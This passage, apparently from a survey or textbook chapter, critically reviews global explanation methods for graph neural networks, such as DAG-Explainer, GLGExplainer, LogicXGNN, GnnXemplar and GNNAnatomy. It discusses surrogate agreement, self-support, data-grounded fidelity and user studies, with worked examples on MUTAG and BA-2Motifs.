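Suppose an explainer returns a nitro group (NO₂) for the class "mutagen". This gives a rule that classifies a molecule as "mutagen" if it contains NO₂ and "non-mutagen" otherwise. The table compares the rule's predictions with a network's on 100 held-out molecules.

| | Rule: mutagen | Rule: non-mutagen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network: mutagen | 58 | 12 | 70 |
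| Network: non-mutagen | 6 | 24 | 30 |

The rule and the network agree on 58 + 24 = 82 molecules, while always answering "mutagen" would agree with the network on 70. The rule beats this majority-class baseline on 24 molecules and loses to it on 12. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time, so 100 graphs are barely enough to distinguish them. Averaging the agreement rates within each class makes the baseline easier to see, because always giving the same answer then scores 0.50, while the rule scores (58/70 + 24/30)/2 = 0.81.

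A rule's agreement with the network differs from its accuracy on the labels. Suppose the network classifies 80 of the 100 molecules correctly, including 14 of the 18 on which it and the nitro rule disagree. The rule then classifies 70 correctly, the 66 that both get right plus the 4 that only the rule gets right. A perfect surrogate would classify 80 correctly, because it would copy all the network's predictions, including its mistakes. A rule that predicted every label correctly would agree with the network on only 80 molecules, fewer than the nitro rule's 82.

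High agreement is also easy to achieve with a surrogate that is too complex to understand. A copy of the network would make the same predictions for all 100 molecules without explaining how the network makes them, so the surrogate's size matters as much as its agreement score.

### DAG-Explainer: motifs that separate the classes

The simplest surrogate assigns a graph to a class if the graph contains a certain motif. DAG-Explainer, Lv and Chen's method, looks for motifs that get a high class score from the network, occur in real graphs, and discriminate between classes.

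DAG-Explainer first collects subgraphs of three to seven nodes that occur often enough in the dataset. Among the graphs containing each subgraph, it counts those the network assigns to the class (the subgraph's support) and those the network assigns elsewhere (its denial). It then builds a set of subgraphs step by step, choosing at random among the additions that most improve a weighted sum, which increases with class score and total support and decreases with denial and set size. A vote over 1,000 runs selects the final set.

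The main test of discrimination is

self-support = support / (support + denial)

Self-support is a rule's precision measured against the network's output instead of the label. For the nitro rule above, it is 58/64 = 0.91. The table shows results for a graph convolutional network trained on MUTAG. Glocal is another method that mines subgraphs from the data.

| Explainer | Average class score | Self-support | Motifs in the final set |
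|---|---|---|---|
| DAG-Explainer | 1.000 | 1.000 | 4 |
| Glocal | 1.000 | 0.665 | 1 |
| XGNN | 1.000 | its graphs occur in no molecule | – |

Self-support distinguishes the three explainers, which the class score can't do. Glocal's motif occurs in every molecule, so a rule based on it would always predict "mutagen", and its self-support is the share of all molecules that the network classifies as mutagenic.

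DAG-Explainer's perfect self-support score is limited evidence for its motifs, because self-support doesn't count the members of a class that lack the motif. Lv and Chen don't report what share of the class the four motifs cover together. On MUTAG, a motif could enter the search if it occurred in 1% of the molecules, or two of the 188. If a motif occurred in only two molecules and had nothing to do with the class, there would still be a 44% chance that the network calls both mutagenic, which would give the motif a perfect score. Lv and Chen also measured self-support on the same data they took the motifs from. Recall on new molecules, which was 58/70 for the nitro rule, would show how much of the class the motifs miss.

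### Formulas, and the drawings that stand for them

GLGExplainer explains a network with a logical formula over concepts instead of single motifs. Each concept is a cluster of the subgraphs that PGExplainer returns. GLGExplainer fits the formula to the network's outputs, then shows the user an example of each concept.

Geng and colleagues object that researchers score the formula on the concepts, although users see only the drawings. If a cluster mixes different subgraphs, its drawing may represent it badly. They propose data-grounded fidelity, which scores the explanation in the final graph form that users see:

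1. Search each test graph for an exact copy of each drawn subgraph.
2. Use the results to decide which class rules hold.
3. Count the graph as correct only if exactly one rule holds and its class matches the network's output.
4. Weight the classes so that small ones aren't swamped by large ones.

The table compares the two scoring methods. GraphTrail is a rule-based explainer from 2024 that builds formulas from computation trees, which record how messages reach a node. BBBP contains molecules labelled by whether they cross the blood–brain barrier, NCI1 contains molecules labelled by anticancer activity, and IMDB contains networks of film actors. All figures are percentages, and a dash means GLGExplainer found no rules.

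| Dataset | GLGExplainer: concepts | GLGExplainer: drawings | GraphTrail: concepts | GraphTrail: drawings | LogicXGNN: data-grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 57.5 | 31.1 | 84.7 | 79.8 | 82.7 |
| BBBP | 52.5 | – | 97.2 | 50.0 | 85.3 |
| Mutagenicity | 62.2 | 39.0 | 73.9 | 65.9 | 81.4 |
| NCI1 | 58.1 | 9.6 | 68.7 | 60.0 | 73.8 |
| IMDB | 53.5 | 0.0 | 66.7 | 35.4 | 74.2 |

GraphTrail's drop from 97.2% to 50.0% on BBBP is the clearest example. Its drawings for that dataset were all chemically invalid and matched no molecule, so its rule put every molecule in the same class. GLGExplainer can score below 50% because its prediction for a graph counts as wrong when the rules for both classes hold or neither does.

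Geng and colleagues traced GraphTrail's invalid drawings to a programming error. One function matches the nodes of two versions of a graph by their position in a list, although the order can differ between versions, and a comment in the code marks the step as incorrect. The drop therefore shows that the drawings mislead users, but GraphTrail may still have found a formula that describes the network well. Geng and colleagues also overstate the problem when they write in their introduction that none of GraphTrail's subgraphs for Mutagenicity was valid, since 61.9% were valid in their own results.

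### LogicXGNN

LogicXGNN, their own method, ties each concept to a specific shape from the start:

1. Fit a decision tree to the graph embeddings to find the few entries, and the cut-offs, that best predict the network's output.
2. Describe each node by the shape of its neighbourhood and by whether its own representation exceeds those cut-offs. Each such combination is a predicate.
3. Record which predicates occur in each training graph, and fit a second decision tree that predicts the network's output from them.
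4. Where two predicates share a shape, fit another tree that separates them by node features, such as the element of the central atom.

In a small example with five graphs, the result is a rule anyone could apply: a graph belongs to class 1 if at least one node has exactly two neighbours.

LogicXGNN has the highest data-grounded score on all five datasets, but the comparison favours it. A predicate counts as present if LogicXGNN finds a matching subgraph or if the learned feature rule holds, while the other two methods need an exact copy of a drawn subgraph. Geng and colleagues also report LogicXGNN's best result across several tree depths. Scoring LogicXGNN only on its drawn subgraphs would be a fairer test.

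On the Mutagenicity dataset, LogicXGNN's rules agree with the network's predictions on 81% of the molecules but match the true labels on only 69%. The network itself predicts about 79% of the labels correctly.

Geng and colleagues count LogicXGNN's result on BAMultiShapes as a success because it fully recovered the labelling rule with a tree of depth ten. But the network was only 80.5% accurate on that dataset, so the labelling rule would match the network's predictions on only about 80% of the graphs. A tree that deep can also have up to 1,024 branches, too many for most readers to follow.

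Another odd result is that LogicXGNN agreed 100% of the time with two other architectures that reached only 47.5% accuracy on BAMultiShapes, most likely because these networks predicted the same class for every graph. A majority-class baseline would have exposed this. Class weights can't correct for it when a network predicts only one class.

### Concepts inside the network

In *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*, Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues look at single neurons, whereas the methods so far fit a rule to the network's outputs or embeddings. A neuron here is one entry of the node representations, so it has a value at every node. They search for a logical description of the nodes where this value is high, combining simple conditions such as "is carbon" or "is next to oxygen" with "and", "or" and "not".

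A description's score is the intersection over union of the nodes it fits and the nodes where the neuron is active, multiplied by the share of the neuron's total activation that falls on the nodes it fits. Suppose a neuron has the value 2 at four nodes and 0 elsewhere, and a description fits five nodes, including three of those four. The intersection over union is 3/6 and the share is 6/8, so the score is 0.375.

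On MUTAG, Xuanyuan and colleagues found one neuron that responds to carbon rings, at least three that respond to NO₂, and another that responds to everything else in the molecule. For networks of film actors, one neuron responds to actors with at most seven neighbours and favours the class "action", while another responds to those with at most five and favours "romance". Such a small difference in count would be hard to show in a drawing.

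The model-level explanation consists of the descriptions of all neurons whose final weights favour the class. This gives a more direct view of the network than a rule fitted from outside, but even good descriptions of each neuron may not predict the class well, because the class score depends on how strongly all the neurons respond together, which the descriptions leave out.

*GnnXemplar* tested the method's predictions on node classification tasks. It assigned a node to a class if any of the class's subgraphs was present, and agreement with the model was between 0.50 and 0.56 on the five datasets where the method ran. This is weak evidence against neuron-level concepts, because the rule ignored the neurons' weights. Geng and colleagues left the method out of their comparison because it provides importance scores rather than a decision rule for each class.

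### Rules written by a language model

*GnnXemplar* introduces a method that returns rules in English. The method picks representative nodes in the embedding space. For each one, it gives a language model summaries of nodes that the representative stands for and nodes that it doesn't. The language model writes a short program to separate the two groups and revises it up to five times, using the nodes on which the program fails. Finally, it translates the program into English.

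The rules' agreement with the network ranged from 0.78 to 0.93 on eight datasets. The rules can describe even an inaccurate network well. On Amazon-ratings, where the task is to predict a product's average review score, agreement was 0.82 although the network was only 46% accurate.

Model-level explanations can also reveal why a network fails. In a dataset of users on a question-and-answer site, inactive users mostly connect to active ones, but the rule for "inactive" described users surrounded by other inactive users. *GnnXemplar* compared the network's outputs with the labels in some of these neighbourhoods and found that the network had wrongly classified the neighbours as inactive too, so the rule matched the network's behaviour.

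However, the summaries include the classes the network predicted for each node's neighbours. In a citation network, where papers mostly cite others on the same topic, a rule could achieve high agreement by copying the neighbours' predicted class. Such a rule describes a pattern in the network's outputs but doesn't explain how the network reached them, and nobody can apply it without running the network first. A useful baseline would give each node the most common predicted class among its neighbours.

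The agreement scores also measure the programs, while users read the English translations, so Geng and colleagues' objection to scoring concepts instead of drawings applies here too.

### GNNAnatomy: a linear model on small subgraphs

GNNAnatomy, by Lu and colleagues, uses a simple surrogate model. It describes each graph by 29 numbers, the relative frequencies of all connected shapes with three, four or five nodes. A linear model followed by softmax predicts the network's class probabilities from these frequencies. The explanation for a class is the shape that contributes most to that class's score.

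The design responds to three objections to earlier methods. The first is that they rely on graphs the network classifies with maximum confidence, so the surrogate has to match the network's outputs on all graphs, including uncertain ones. The second is that they give only one explanation per class, so an interactive display lets users explain part of a class separately. The third is that users have to trust the explanations without enough evidence, especially when another black box produced them. A linear surrogate is easier to inspect, but it can't express every rule. For example, it can't represent "exactly two of three motifs", because a third motif would have to lower a score that the first two raised.

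The choice of measure also affects how well the surrogate appears to match the network. In an earlier version of GNNAnatomy with a larger surrogate, Lu and colleagues reported a cosine similarity of 0.93 between the two models' probabilities on 554 discussion threads. But 453 of the threads belonged to one class, so a model that gave that class a probability of 0.82 for every thread would score about 0.84 against a confident and accurate network.

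On BA-2Motifs, GNNAnatomy singled out the triangle. Lu and colleagues conclude that the network recognises houses by their triangles and treats any graph without one as "not a house". They retrained the surrogate ten times, each time on the triangle and 15 randomly chosen shapes. It picked the triangle five times and a triangle with one extra edge the other five. But the whole house was probably missing from about half of the runs, so the test doesn't show that the surrogate would consistently pick the triangle over the house.

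### When the surrogate agrees for another reason

The main objection to surrogates is that they can match a network's predictions while relying on different features. In BA-2Motifs, every house graph can be identified by its triangle, its square, the complete house, or the one extra edge it has compared with graphs in the other class. Rules based on any one of these features give identical answers on the whole dataset, so if one agrees with the network perfectly, they all do. Testing on more graphs of the same kind won't show which feature the network uses.

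Real data has the same problem in a milder form. If nitro groups usually occur on carbon rings, a rule about rings can match the predictions of a network that detects only nitro groups.

The remedy is to build graphs on which the rival rules disagree. The table gives an example for BA-2Motifs. Each graph has 25 nodes and consists of a tree with the listed motifs attached.

| Motifs attached to the tree | Triangle rule | Square rule | House rule | More than 25 edges |
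|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | house | house | house | house |
| Triangle | house | cycle | cycle | cycle |
| Square | cycle | house | cycle | cycle |
| Triangle and square, apart | house | house | cycle | house |
| Two five-node cycles | cycle | cycle | cycle | house |

Each rule has its own column of answers, so running the network on a few hundred graphs of each kind would show which rule, if any, describes it best. Only the first kind resembles the training data. The others are therefore a poor guide to the network's accuracy, but they show how it behaves where the rules differ.

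Wang and Shen used this approach to test their interpretation of the House-X and Complete-4 drawings. BAMultiShapes contains some separating graphs by design, because graphs with all three motifs distinguish "exactly two" from "at least two". However, the agreement scores for LogicXGNN and GnnXemplar come from ordinary test data, where features that occur together in training still occur together. Testing their rules on purpose-built graphs would be a useful next step.

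### Can people use the explanation?

People have to interpret a formula that a program can apply exactly. Xuanyuan and colleagues account for this by defining a concept as interpretable if its description lets a practitioner accurately predict where it applies. User studies can test this directly by asking people to predict outputs, rather than asking only which explanation they prefer.

*GnnXemplar*'s study in 2025 asked for preferences. Its 60 participants had a background in computer science or engineering and at least basic knowledge of machine learning. Each answered five questions that showed the same explanation as a text rule and as a drawing of subgraphs, and chose the one that better communicated the network's reasoning. They preferred the text in 200 of 300 choices. (One passage in the appendix gives 275 choices, which doesn't fit 60 people and five questions.)

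One person's five answers aren't independent, so the count by person is better evidence. Of the 60 participants, 45 chose text more often and 15 chose drawings, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The preference for text was weakest, at 36 to 24, on a question that deliberately used a small, simple drawing. This suggests text helps most when the drawing is crowded.

Participants didn't have to predict anything, so the study shows which format people like, but not whether they understood the rule or whether the rule was true of the network. They could just as easily have preferred a false rule that was clearly written.

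Lv and Chen showed 40 postgraduate students in computer science model-level explanations and 20 graphs from each dataset, and asked them to predict how the network would classify each graph. They labelled the classes only "A" and "B" so that participants couldn't guess the true label from its name.

For graphs with and without cycles, participants predicted between 88% and 91% of the outputs correctly. For one of the two networks, their accuracy was 88.1% with DAG-Explainer and 88.0% with Glocal. MUTAG was much harder. Participants saw explanations only for the mutagenic class and selected the molecules they expected the network to classify as mutagenic. The table shows the results for the graph convolutional network.

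| Explanations shown | Molecules selected, out of 20 | Network's mutagens missed | Network's non-mutagens selected | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAG-Explainer | 5.1 | 65% | 16% | 62.3% |
| XGNN | 1.5 | 92% | 7% | 55.2% |
| Glocal | 17.2 | 19% | 91% | 46.2% |

These figures imply that the network had classified ten of the 20 molecules as mutagenic, so someone who selected no molecules would have been right half the time. DAG-Explainer's motifs helped only a little. The reported accuracies also don't match the error rates, which imply accuracies of 59.4%, 50.5% and 44.7%.

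The Glocal row shows why a prediction task is informative. Glocal's motif occurs in every molecule, so participants were applying the explanation correctly when they selected almost all of them. Their poor accuracy therefore showed that the explanation was useless for prediction. A preference study might have missed this, because the drawing doesn't show that the motif is in every molecule.

Lv and Chen don't report a control group that worked without explanations. A good control group would see a few real graphs from each class instead, since people might learn just as much from examples. In the task with cycles, the networks were at least 98% accurate, so anyone who worked out the labelling rule could predict nearly every output, even if the network used a different rule. Asking people about graphs where the network's output departs from the labelling rule would test whether the explanation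 had taught them about the network. The Gabriel graphs that Wang and Shen's network misclassified as acyclic would be good candidates.
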